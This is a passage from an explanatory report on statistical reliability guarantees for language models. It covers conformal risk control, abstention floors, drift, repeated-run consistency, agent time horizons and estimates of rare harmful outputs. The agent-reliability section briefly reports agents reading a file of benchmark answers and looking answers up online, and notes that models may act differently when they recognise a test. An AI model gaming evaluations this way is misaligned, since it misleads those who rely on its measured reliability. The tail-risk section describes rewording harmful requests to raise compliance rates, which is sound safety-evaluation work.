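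Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues applied the method to an agent that carries out tasks on websites, such as finding a hotel. The agent succeeded on about 60% of single attempts. The system then made further attempts when a model judged the earlier ones incomplete. At least one attempt succeeded more than 65% of the time, with fewer than two attempts on average, and the figure approached 80% with more attempts. Another language model judged which attempts had succeeded, and someone still has to pick the successful one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest running the attempts in a simulation and letting the user choose a plan, so that a failed attempt does not book the wrong hotel.

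In another experiment, a chatbot asked for clarification until a question was clear enough to answer. Higher targets required more clarifying questions, though the chatbot did not always ask the maximum number. Conf-Gen can also include "abstain" as an output that automatically counts as meeting the target. This ensures that the method always has a valid setting, but the guarantee is uninformative for cases in which the system abstains.

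### Deleting doubtful claims

A long response may be mostly right, so rejecting all of it for one error also discards correct claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, had GPT-4 split each of its responses into separate claims, then rewrote the response without the doubtful ones. They scored each claim by counting how many of five more responses to the same prompt contained it. For each calibration response, they found the lowest score threshold that left only correct claims, and they set the cutoff for new responses at a quantile of these thresholds. After the deletions, a new response contains no false claims with probability at least 1 − α, a guarantee that an empty response also satisfies.

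The researchers used 50 prompts from each of three collections and labelled the claims themselves, because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' earlier labels. The method raised the share of short biographies without false claims from about 25% to about 80% by removing roughly half the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share of answers without false claims by about 15 percentage points by removing a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing about a tenth. In a biography of a Canadian journalist, it removed a birth date and an award nomination but kept the outline of his career.

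Fifty prompts are enough for a guarantee that holds on average, but individual results can still vary widely. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split each collection into 25 prompts for calibration and 25 for testing, the share of correct responses had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Much of this variation comes from testing on only 25 prompts.

Deleting claims suits responses whose parts are useful separately. If the invoice reader writes a summary with the supplier, the date and the amount due, the company might still use the supplier and date when the amount is missing. But if the company only needs the amount, deleting that claim is the same as declining the invoice.

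### Choosing a safer prompt

A company can also apply the guarantee when choosing the model's instructions, or prompt. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) compute an upper bound on each candidate prompt's risk and reject any prompt whose bound exceeds the limit. The company can then pick the most useful of the remaining prompts. The system still answers every request, but its answers may be less helpful than they would have been with the best of the rejected prompts.

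The researchers used this method on a chatbot that had to be helpful without being toxic. They wanted 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of responses would have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. They tested 20 prompts on 3,500 user messages. On new messages, the prompt with the highest average helpfulness exceeded the toxicity limit, while the best prompt that passed the test stayed within it. The guarantee sets no limit on the toxicity of the most toxic 7.5% of responses.

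In a second experiment, a model summarised patients' medical questions for doctors. This time the limit applied to the Gini coefficient, which measured how unevenly quality was spread across the summaries. Meeting the limit meant accepting a prompt with slightly lower average quality. A third experiment used 500 problems to bound the average failure rate of a code-writing model with a single prompt. This did not reduce quality, because the researchers had already chosen the prompt and needed only a bound on its failures. Zollo and colleagues caution that these guarantees do not apply to each individual user.

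### The least a system must decline

The most direct way to lower the error rate is to answer only when confidence is above a threshold. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the smallest share of requests that a system must decline to meet a given target. Let a be the answer rate. The base error rate μ combines the errors on requests that the system answers with those it would have made on the requests it declines:

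μ = a × (error rate if answered) + (1 − a) × (error rate if declined)

The guarantee requires the error rate among answered requests to be at most α. The error rate among declined requests cannot be more than 1. So μ ≤ aα + (1 − a), which rearranges to

1 − a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

For the invoice reader, with μ = 5% and α = 1%, this abstention floor is 0.04/0.99, or about 4.0%. In a batch of 10,000 invoices with 500 that the reader would get wrong, the company must send at least 405 to a clerk. If the reader would have got all 405 wrong, that leaves 95 errors among 9,595 answers, just under 1%.

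Kotte's main example is a named-entity task, in which a model finds the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. The largest model tested had an error rate of 24%, so at α = 10% it must decline at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of the texts. A much smaller model with an error rate of 42% must decline at least 35.6%. The loss in this task is graded, since a model can find some of the names and miss others. If the largest possible loss is M, which is below 1, the minimum share a model must decline rises to (μ − α)/(M − α), because declining a request then removes less error.

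A system reaches the floor only if it would have got every declined request completely wrong. In practice, a system that uses confidence scores to decide what to decline also declines many requests it would have got right. If only one in five of the declined invoices would have been wrong, the 1 in the denominator becomes 0.2, and the invoice reader must decline 0.04/0.19, or 21%, of invoices. If the confidence scores are no better than chance, the error rate among answers stays at 5% however many invoices it declines.

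The algebra is simple, as Kotte acknowledges, but it lets a company check whether a target is worth pursuing before calibrating anything. Because the company has to estimate μ from a sample, it should allow for uncertainty in the estimate. A more accurate reader can lower the floor, unlike a larger calibration set or a tighter statistical bound. If μ falls from 5% to 2%, the floor falls from 4.0% to 1.0%.

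In the OCBC invoice results, the small model was wrong on 48.3% of fields, so by the same formula at most 57.4% of fields could skip review at a 10% error target. The full system let 49.4% skip review. If the second model and the other checks only selected values and did not correct them, the system was already fairly close to the limit, and most further improvement would have to come from reading the invoices more accurately.

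### How often certification succeeds

Kotte then tried to certify six open models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, on eight datasets. The tasks were finding named entities, answering factual questions, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting data as JSON. With up to six ways of measuring confidence and four error levels from 5% to 20%, there were 716 configurations.

In each one, Kotte started with the highest confidence threshold and tested lower ones in turn, stopping at the first that failed. This order avoids the usual correction for multiple tests. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes the test, and the probability of that is at most δ, here 10%. Each test uses only the requests that the system would answer at that threshold. For the invoice reader, declined invoices would not count towards the 299 needed for α = 1%.

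Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of the 716 configurations, empirical Bernstein certified 72, and a betting method certified 80, which is still only 11.2%. In the 51 configurations that all three certified, the system declined an average of 7.6% of test requests with Hoeffding's bound, 6.9% with empirical Bernstein and 6.2% with the betting method. None of the certified configurations exceeded its error level on the test data. When Kotte repeated the experiment with five different random splits, the betting method issued 409 certificates, of which one failed.

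Certification was rare mainly because the models made so many errors. The table shows averages for the five smaller models. It also shows the share of model, dataset and confidence score combinations that the best bound certified when Kotte relaxed the target.

| Task | Average error rate | Least share declined at α = 10% | Certified at α = 30% | Certified at α = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 46% | 40.0% | 16% | 28% |
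| Factual questions | 62% | 57.8% | 8% | 13% |
| Multiple choice | 42% | 35.6% | 11% | 19% |
| JSON extraction | 3% | 0% | Nearly all | Nearly all |

JSON extraction needed no abstention because its error rate was already below the target. On the hardest set of factual questions, where the average error rate was 80%, no configuration passed, even at α = 20%. A target of 30% or 40% would be far too loose for paying invoices, though Kotte thinks it could be useful for sorting requests when the alternative is no guarantee.

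Weak confidence scores also contributed. The models' average stated confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. The best general-purpose score was agreement between repeated answers. In Kotte's tests, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one between 60% and 82% of the time, depending on the dataset. Combining several scores improved the ranking slightly but did not certify any configuration that a single score had not.

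These counts come from models that are now well behind the best available, and a stronger model could be certified on many more of the same tasks. Within one family of models, the average error rate fell from 49% to 36% as size grew from 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. Most thresholds failed when Kotte applied them to a different dataset.

### Hard and unusual requests

With a single confidence threshold, the overall error rate can be low while the rate on invoices from new suppliers is still high. A conditional guarantee fixes this because it holds separately for each kind of request.

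The company could calibrate a separate threshold for new suppliers, but it would need enough of their invoices. If these make up 5% of the total, the company would have to go through about 5,980 invoices to collect 299 from new suppliers. Without further assumptions, no method can give an exact guarantee for every possible kind of invoice unless its answers are too vague to be useful. Each new invoice differs in some way from all the earlier ones, so the earlier invoices' scores are informative about it only if similar invoices have similar errors.

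In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) offer a compromise in which the user chooses the groups or features that matter. Their method fits a threshold that varies with those features, using quantile regression to estimate a chosen quantile of the scores for each combination of features. On average over calibration sets, the guarantee then holds within every chosen group, even when the groups overlap.

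They tested the conditional method on GPT-3.5's biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, allowing up to three false claims in each, and grouped the people by page views. With Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold, biographies of obscure people failed more often. The conditional method kept the failure rate close to the target in every group by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones.

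A strict guarantee can remove most of a response's content. On a collection of medical questions, requiring a 90% chance of no unsupported claims left only 24% of the original claims. Cherian and colleagues raised this to 39% by learning a better combination of confidence scores. They then let the guarantee vary by question, choosing each level to keep at least 70% of the claims, and in most cases at least that many were kept. The levels ranged from 50% to 85%. For a question about the shingles vaccine, the 90% guarantee removed almost the whole response, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it.

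These varying levels were well calibrated. Responses with a stated 70% chance of being free of unsupported claims were free of them about 70% of the time. But GPT-3.5 produced the labels by comparing each claim with a reference answer that was often also written by a language model. An invoice reader of this kind would attach a different probability to each amount, which could help a clerk decide what to check first but would not satisfy a fixed limit of 1%.

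Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, apply a similar method to sets of sampled answers. A separate model scores each answer, and the threshold is looser for questions that appear harder, so the system keeps more answers to them. The table compares a single threshold with the version of their method that allows for chance variation in the calibration set. For each, it shows the share of sets that contained a correct answer in the group of questions where that share was lowest.

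| Data | Target | Worst group, single threshold | Worst group, varying threshold | Average answers kept, single and varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated questions | 90% | 57.4% | 89.1% | 16.7 and 15.9 |
| Trivia questions | 75% | 56.7% | 74.6% | 1.1 and 1.3 |
| School mathematics | 95% | 79.9% | 88.8% | 4.7 and 4.6 |
| Image captions | 97% | 85.2% | 95.2% | 1.8 and 1.4 |

The varying threshold made up most of the shortfall in the worst group, usually without making the sets longer. It still missed the 95% target on the hardest mathematics problems, partly because the theorem covers smooth changes in estimated difficulty, not the five separate groups in the test. Ye and colleagues also tried shortening the sets by dropping every answer drawn after the best one, but the shortened sets contained a right answer less often. On the trivia questions with an 80% target, only 76.2% of them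 did.

On the mathematics problems, a much simpler rule, keeping only the answer with the best score, did nearly as well. It was right 96.4% of the time overall and 86.5% in the worst group. The varying threshold improved the worst group by about two percentage points, but the user had to choose among four or five answers instead of getting one.

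## Does a guarantee survive a change of wording, run or setting?

A company that calibrates its invoice reader in January will probably still be using the same threshold in June, when it may have new suppliers, new scanners and reworded instructions. A reader that makes errors on 0.5% of invoices from long-standing suppliers and 10% of those from new ones meets a 1% limit while new suppliers send 5% of the invoices. If their share rises to 15%, the overall error rate becomes 0.85 × 0.5% + 0.15 × 10%, or about 1.9%, which breaks the guarantee even though the reader is as accurate as before on each kind of invoice. The company can't detect this from the calibration set, which contains only January's mix.

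Kotte tested how well thresholds calibrated on one dataset work on another dataset with the same task. The study applied thresholds for finding names in news articles to two other text collections, and thresholds for trivia questions to a different set of factual questions. With the thresholds fixed, the error rate among the answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers, and in the other two the model declined nearly everything.

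The new datasets were also very hard for these models, with base error rates between 40% and 84%. By the abstention floor, a system with a base rate of 40% must decline at least a third of requests to reach 10% error on the rest, and at a base rate of 84% it must decline at least 82%. The transfers therefore test the effect of a threshold from the wrong source together with the effect of an almost unreachable target.

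Milder changes also caused failures. When Kotte split datasets by date or source document instead of at random, to imitate drift over time, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 configurations. Making difficult cases up to three times as common raised the share of failures from 8% to 56%.

### Thresholds that adapt

One remedy is to move the threshold as results come in. Adaptive conformal inference does this after every request:

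new threshold = old threshold + γ × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the reader answered and was wrong, and 0 if it was right or declined. The step size γ sets how fast the threshold moves. With α = 1% and γ = 0.01, the step size in Kotte's main runs, a wrong amount raises the threshold by 0.0099 and any other invoice lowers it by 0.0001. It takes 99 invoices without an error to undo the effect of one error. (Kotte prints the subtraction the other way round, which would make the reader bolder after each mistake.)

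This worked well on the milder changes, cutting the failures under drift from 15 of 25 to one and keeping them below 12% when difficult cases became more common. It did no better than a fixed threshold on the 16 transfers, where it missed the target 14 times at each of seven step sizes.

Adding up all the moves shows what the rule controls. After T requests,

average loss = α + (final threshold − starting threshold) / (γT)

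Since the threshold stays between 0 and 1, the last term is at most 1/(γT). With γ = 0.01, this bound is ten percentage points after 1,000 requests and a tenth of a point after 100,000. The equation is only arithmetic, so it holds even if the confidence scores are random numbers, as long as the threshold never gets stuck at the end of its range.

For the same reason, it fixes only a long-run average over all requests. A reader that declines 90% of invoices and gets 10% of the rest wrong has an average loss of 1%. Errors can also bunch together. After 5,000 invoices without an error, the threshold has dropped by 0.5, say from 0.9 to 0.4. If a batch of bad scans then arrives, it takes about 50 errors to raise the threshold back to 0.9. On Kotte's transfers, even the average loss over all requests exceeded 10% in 11 of the 16 runs at γ = 0.01, and the runs that stayed within 10% declined between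 75% and 100% of requests.

Kotte's other remedy is a monitor that releases an answer only when the evidence so far supports the error level. For each threshold it runs a betting game like the ones used to stop a test early, and it decides whether to release each answer before that answer is marked right or wrong. The monitor never exceeded the target on the 16 transfers, but according to Kotte's abstract it also certified none of them, so it presumably stayed within the limit by declining to answer. On easier material, it answered between 65% and 97% of requests when extracting JSON with a 10% target and when finding names in news articles with a 40% target.

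The monitor needs full feedback, so someone must check whether the withheld answers would have been right, as well as checking the released ones. Kotte proves that feedback on the released answers alone is not enough. If the source of requests can change without restriction, any method that sometimes answers can be made to break its limit. Intuitively, a system that has stopped answering some kind of request gets no more feedback on it, and can find out whether it is safe to resume only by taking a risk.

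In an accounts office, the problem is closer to the opposite. A clerk works out the amount on every invoice the reader declines, so the company can compare this with the amount the reader would have returned. It has no such check on the invoices the reader answered. Suppliers will complain if the company underpays them, but perhaps not if it overpays, so the company would have to keep checking at least a sample of the paid invoices.

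### Weighting for a known change

If the company knows how its mix of invoices has changed, it can correct for the change without new scoring. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 calibration invoices came from new suppliers, whose share of all invoices has since risen from 5% to 15%. The company counts each of those 50 invoices three times (15/5) and each of the others 0.895 times (85/95). The weighted error rate then reflects the current mix, and the company can raise the confidence threshold until that rate is low enough. Conformal prediction can use the same weights in its ranking of calibration scores, which normally count equally.

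Weighting reduces precision because the result depends heavily on a few invoices. A common measure of the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Here it falls from 1,000 to about 830. If new suppliers sent half of all invoices, each of their 50 invoices would count ten times, and the effective size would be only about 190. That is too few to certify a 1% error rate, even with no errors.

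The method also assumes that the reader's error rate on each kind of invoice has stayed the same. If the company starts deducting early-payment discounts, an amount that used to be right becomes wrong, and reweighting old results won't reveal the change. Reweighting also can't help with a kind of invoice that the calibration set lacks. When drift is gradual and its form is unknown, the company can give recent invoices more weight, but the error rate may then exceed α by an amount that depends on how much the older cases differ from the new ones, which is hard to measure. Kotte points out that reweighting cannot get below the abstention floor. If the base error rate on the new material is 40%, better weights make that clearer but don't lower it.

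### The same request several times

A guarantee can also fail to describe what a user sees because the same request gets different answers on different runs. Evaluators use two measures for repeated runs. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

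A model that is right 90% of the time will get at least one of four runs right 99.99% of the time, but all four only 66% of the time. At 99% accuracy, the chance of 70 successes in a row is 0.99^70, or about one half.

The two measures differ widely only when failures vary from run to run. Reader A, which always fails on the same 1% of invoices, scores 99% on both measures for any k. Reader B, which has a 1% chance of error on every run, scores almost 100% on pass@70 and 49% on pass^70. But in a day's batch of 70 different invoices, either reader has about an even chance of making at least one error. A company that pays each invoice once mostly cares about how a reader does on new invoices, which is a different test from repeating the same request.

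Rabanser and colleagues argue that failures concentrated on particular tasks are easier to manage, because a company can give those tasks to people. To do this, the company must be able to recognise the tasks beforehand. Majority voting, the remedy for scattered failures, suits a model that only reads text much better than an agent that takes actions, because a company can't issue a refund three times and then choose among the results.

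Real models fail in both ways. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tests agents on software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on every run of every task, it would have succeeded all six times on only 1.6% of the tasks. So raising the overall success rate to the power k can badly understate how often k runs all succeed.

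### How steady current agents are

The study by Rabanser and colleagues is the broadest attempt to measure steadiness separately from accuracy. Its latest version, on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, covers 15 agents, one more than the February 2026 preprint. The study tests them on the benchmarks τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and GAIA, which has open-ended questions that often require browsing the web. The table describes most of the twelve metrics, which all run from 0 to 1, and lists the agents' lowest and highest scores.

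| Metric | What it compares | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: outcome | Success or failure over repeated runs of a task | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency: action mix | How often each kind of action occurs in different runs | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency: action order | The order of the actions in different runs | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency: resources | Cost, time and similar quantities in different runs | 0.68–0.81 |
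| Robustness: faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness: structure | Accuracy after harmless changes such as reordered data fields, relative to normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness: wording | Accuracy after rephrasing the instructions, relative to normal accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability: calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
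| Predictability: discrimination | Confidence on tasks that succeeded and on tasks that failed | 0.54–0.75 |

The agents coped well with broken tools and rearranged data, but rewording hurt some badly. A score of 0.76 means that an agent lost roughly a quarter of its successes when the researchers changed only the wording. Even a score that looks excellent may be too low for a guarantee. Suppose the invoice reader normally has a 0.9% error rate and scores 0.99 for wording. Rewording then lowers its accuracy from 99.1% to 98.1%, which raises its error rate to 1.9% and breaks a 1% guarantee.

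Discrimination matters most for a system that declines doubtful requests. It is measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent got 80.0% of tasks right but scored only 0.54. A company that used this agent's stated confidence to decide which tasks to pass to a clerk would do little better than choosing at random. Calibration has improved in recent models, but it doesn't solve this problem. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same on the tasks it will fail as on the rest.

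Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the open-ended questions. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both since overtaken by newer models, were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Princeton attributes to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

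Part of this comparison is less damning than it looks because of how the outcome metric is defined. The metric equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which a task succeeded, so it is 1 if all runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scored 0.80, higher than most of the more capable agents. As models improve, many tasks that used to fail every time start to give mixed results, so the score can fall while the agent is getting better. Readers also pointed out a more basic fault in the preprint's formula, which gave a task zero unless every run agreed. Four successes in five counted the same as an even split, while the corrected formula gives that task 0.36.

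The researchers also fixed several flaws in the test. Agents could access a file containing the answers, the names of other files revealed which benchmark it was, and some agents looked up the answers in online copies of the benchmark. An error rate measured under these conditions would not carry over to real work, where nobody supplies the answers. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it.

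### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Results on difficult tasks don't show whether a model is consistent on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests 18 models, including the newest, on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with a seed question and three close variants.

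The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and the variants in a family. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, 92.4%. The lowest among 12 models the researchers singled out was 18.6%.

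Each of the top five models got at least one answer right in every family, so a company could not fix the problem by listing families that these models are unable to solve. But 73% of the wrong answers came from questions about what is visible in an image, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text and symbols. For the invoice reader, which works from scans, sending poor images to a clerk would probably prevent more errors than letting the model reason for longer.

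Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong in four tries. The set is therefore much harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, and the percentages don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. The gap between single-try and consistent performance is more informative. It is also closing. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by the leading models over the preceding six months.

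### Longer tasks and higher success rates

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which an agent has a given success rate, normally 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the 50% time horizon at up to 27 hours for public models. A company considering a guarantee needs to know the time horizon at a success rate of 80%, 99% or higher.

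METR obtains horizons by fitting a curve to an agent's results on tasks of different lengths. If h is the 50% horizon, the curve for a task of length t has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β measures how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% gives t = h / 4^(1/β), and setting it to 99% gives t = h / 99^(1/β). If β were 1, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to just under seven hours at 80% and about 16 minutes at 99%.

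METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but not a 99% one. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow similarly, since the 50% and 80% horizons have, but that agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. According to an explanation Adams relays in a forum post, the curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit the top and bottom of the range separately. An agent that gets better at the hardest tasks can flatten the curve and so lower its own 80% horizon.

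Horizons also shrink when the setting changes from a benchmark to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, so the agents' 50% horizon on this work was below four hours. The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A single guarantee for "research tasks" would hide differences between kinds of work that are larger than the improvement from March to October.

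In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the task length OpenAI's agents could handle at the 80% level grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's benchmark implied. Naam blames the benchmarks' preference for tasks that a program can mark. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its own capability index. Such comparisons change both the tasks and the grader, so they can't show how much of the drop comes from harder work and how much from stricter marking. Either would void a guarantee calibrated on the benchmark.

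### Harmless rewording

Changes in wording are easier to study because an experimenter can hold everything else fixed. Jo and Wilson had already found that rewording benchmark questions can shift scores systematically. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation and a partial repair. They study random changes that a human reader would ignore, such as typos, invisible characters and a different layout, not changes an attacker has chosen.

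Random disturbances often fail to cancel out on average inside a neural network, because the network's units do not respond in proportion to their inputs. A common kind of unit passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, so an input of −1 gives an output of 0. If a typing error raises or lowers that input by 2 with equal probability, the error averages zero, but the output is either 1 or 0, which averages 0.5. Zhou and colleagues call this shift perturbation-induced bias.

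A shift like this can push the model's score for an answer across the threshold between two choices. Zhou and colleagues' simplest correction is to subtract a constant from the score, which in effect moves the threshold. This needs no labelled answers, but it assumes that the model does well on the original wording. The correction doesn't always help, because in some tasks the shift made the right answer more secure, and in others no constant could improve the results.

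The researchers also derive certificates for random rewording. In one version, if C is the largest average shift over m prompts and V is the largest variance of the score under rewording, then with probability at least 1 − φ no score moves by more than

C + √(Vm/φ)

Subtracting a suitable constant reduces C. At 95% confidence, the second term is about 4.5 standard deviations for one prompt and about 45 for 100 prompts together. The certificate is useful only if the model's preference for its answer is larger than that, so it soon stops being useful as prompts are added. A company could get a sharper figure for its invoice reader by randomly rewording the instructions for each calibration invoice. The ordinary bounds would then cover wording as well, if real users' wordings come from the same source as the random ones.

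The experiments used three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, on classification tasks where the first output token determines the answer. For each task, the researchers sampled 200 examples and reworded each one 200 times. They kept only tasks on which rewording had lowered performance by more than 1%, so the results show how well the repair works on those tasks but can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

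### Noticing that something has changed

All of these remedies depend on the company knowing that a change has occurred. Some changes are hard to see, for example when the provider of a model updates it without notice. Comparing two answers won't settle the matter, since they can differ by chance alone. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test that takes this into account:

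1. Draw a number of outputs under the old conditions and the same number under the new ones.
2. Measure how similar the old outputs are to each other, and how similar they are to the new ones.
3. Compute the difference between these two sets of similarities.
4. Pool all the outputs, shuffle them into two random groups and compute the difference again. Repeat this many times.

If the change had no effect, the old and new outputs are interchangeable, and the difference between them should be similar to the differences between the shuffled groups. If only 1% of the shuffles give a difference at least as large, chance is a poor explanation. The test works on any model a company can query, and it works the same way whether the prompt was reworded or the model was replaced.

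The test had low power in the researchers' own trials, which used eight models that are now very old. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it detected between 2% and 23% of the real changes, while raising the alarm at random would have detected 5%. Even at a false alarm rate of 20%, it detected at most 43%. A finding of "no significant difference" from a test this weak does not justify extending an old guarantee to a new model.

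Changes in the invoice reader are easier to detect, because each amount is right or wrong and the company can compare error rates directly. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 0.5% to 1.5%. The company needs about 1,200 scored invoices from before the update and 1,200 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Certifying the updated reader at 1% from scratch takes 299 invoices, provided none contains an error, so after a known update a fresh test often requires scoring fewer invoices.

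## Can very rare failures be bounded?

If a system handles a million requests a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each, it will fail about once a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one failure on a given day. At the same rate, an accounts office that processes 10,000 invoices a month would average one failure about every eight years. People send language models billions of queries a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. At that volume, the same rate would mean thousands of failures daily.

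Since direct testing at this level takes about 3 million error-free cases, researchers look for shortcuts. Some produce an estimate, which can be too high or too low. Others produce a lower or upper bound on the true rate, which may hold with certainty or only with a stated confidence.

Suppose a company promises at most one failure in a million. A lower bound of two in a million on the failure rate refutes the promise. A lower bound of one in a billion neither supports nor refutes it, because the true rate could still be above or below one in a million. Only an upper bound of one in a million or less can support the promise. An estimate of one in ten million is encouraging, but it can't support the promise until someone shows how far off it could be.

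### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues gave five small open models, all well behind today's best, 313 harmful requests from a public test set, without adding jailbreaks. They first collected one answer per request by always taking the most likely token, then sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

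| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A model that refuses once may therefore still have a small chance of complying. The exact percentages depend heavily on the grader, which was another language model. If it wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, even a perfectly safe model would appear to give a harmful answer to 63% of requests. False alarms were probably rarer than that, at least on Olmo-3-7B's answers, since its figure was 17.9%, but they could still account for part of the increase in the other rows.

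Repeated sampling can also separate models that look alike on a short test. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows the idea from stress tests for electronics. On about 90 safety prompts, models that scored similarly after three answers per prompt had substantially different failure rates when Broadwater sampled more answers at higher temperatures. Broadwater cautions that answers from a live service may not be independent.

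### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples by drawing answers from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, and then correcting for the alteration. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the copy gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise. With k answers x₁ to xₖ from the copy, the estimated failure probability of the original is

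(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Suppose the invoice reader should return 71,522.50 for an invoice, but returns 715,225.00 with probability 0.0001. This error has a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 direct runs. An altered copy that makes the error 20% of the time would make it about 200 times in 1,000 runs. Weighting each occurrence by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, gives an estimate of 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000 = 0.0001, with a relative standard error of about 6%. Direct sampling would need 2.5 million runs to be that precise.

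The estimate is unbiased, which means it is right on average over many repetitions. The copy gives answer x with probability Q(x), and each occurrence counts as P(x)/Q(x), so the average contribution is Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = P(x). This holds for any copy that can produce every failure the original can.

An unbiased estimate can still be too low most of the time. Suppose the reader also returns the subtotal, 60,750.00, with probability 0.0003, but the copy does so with probability only 0.0001. In 90% of tests with 1,000 runs, the copy never returns the subtotal, so the estimate is about 0.0001, a quarter of the true error probability of 0.0004. A company that got this estimate couldn't tell from its results that it was too low. In most of the remaining tests, the subtotal appears once, counts as 3 errors, and raises the estimate to about 0.0031, so the average over all tests is still correct.

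Mixing in answers from the original model limits how much any one answer can affect the estimate. But a failure that the copy misses then appears no more often than in direct sampling, so ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would still take about 3 million answers from the original model.

Angell and colleagues made their copies by shifting the models' internal activations. With 1,000 answers per request, their estimates generally agreed with counts from 10,000 direct samples, and overall their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. This reduction is much smaller than in the invoice example, partly because harmful answers take many forms and no copy makes all of them equally common.

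Direct counts can check these estimates only where failures are fairly common. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with a true rate between about 0.05% and 0.18%. The researchers also left out requests for which the direct count was zero, so estimates far below one in 10,000 depend on the estimation method alone.

Phi-4's estimated chance of answering a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender was five in a trillion. Another language model then reworded the request 25 times without trying to trick Phi-4, and the wording most likely to get an answer had a 0.15% chance. For a request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the chance from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will answer when thousands of people ask in their own words.

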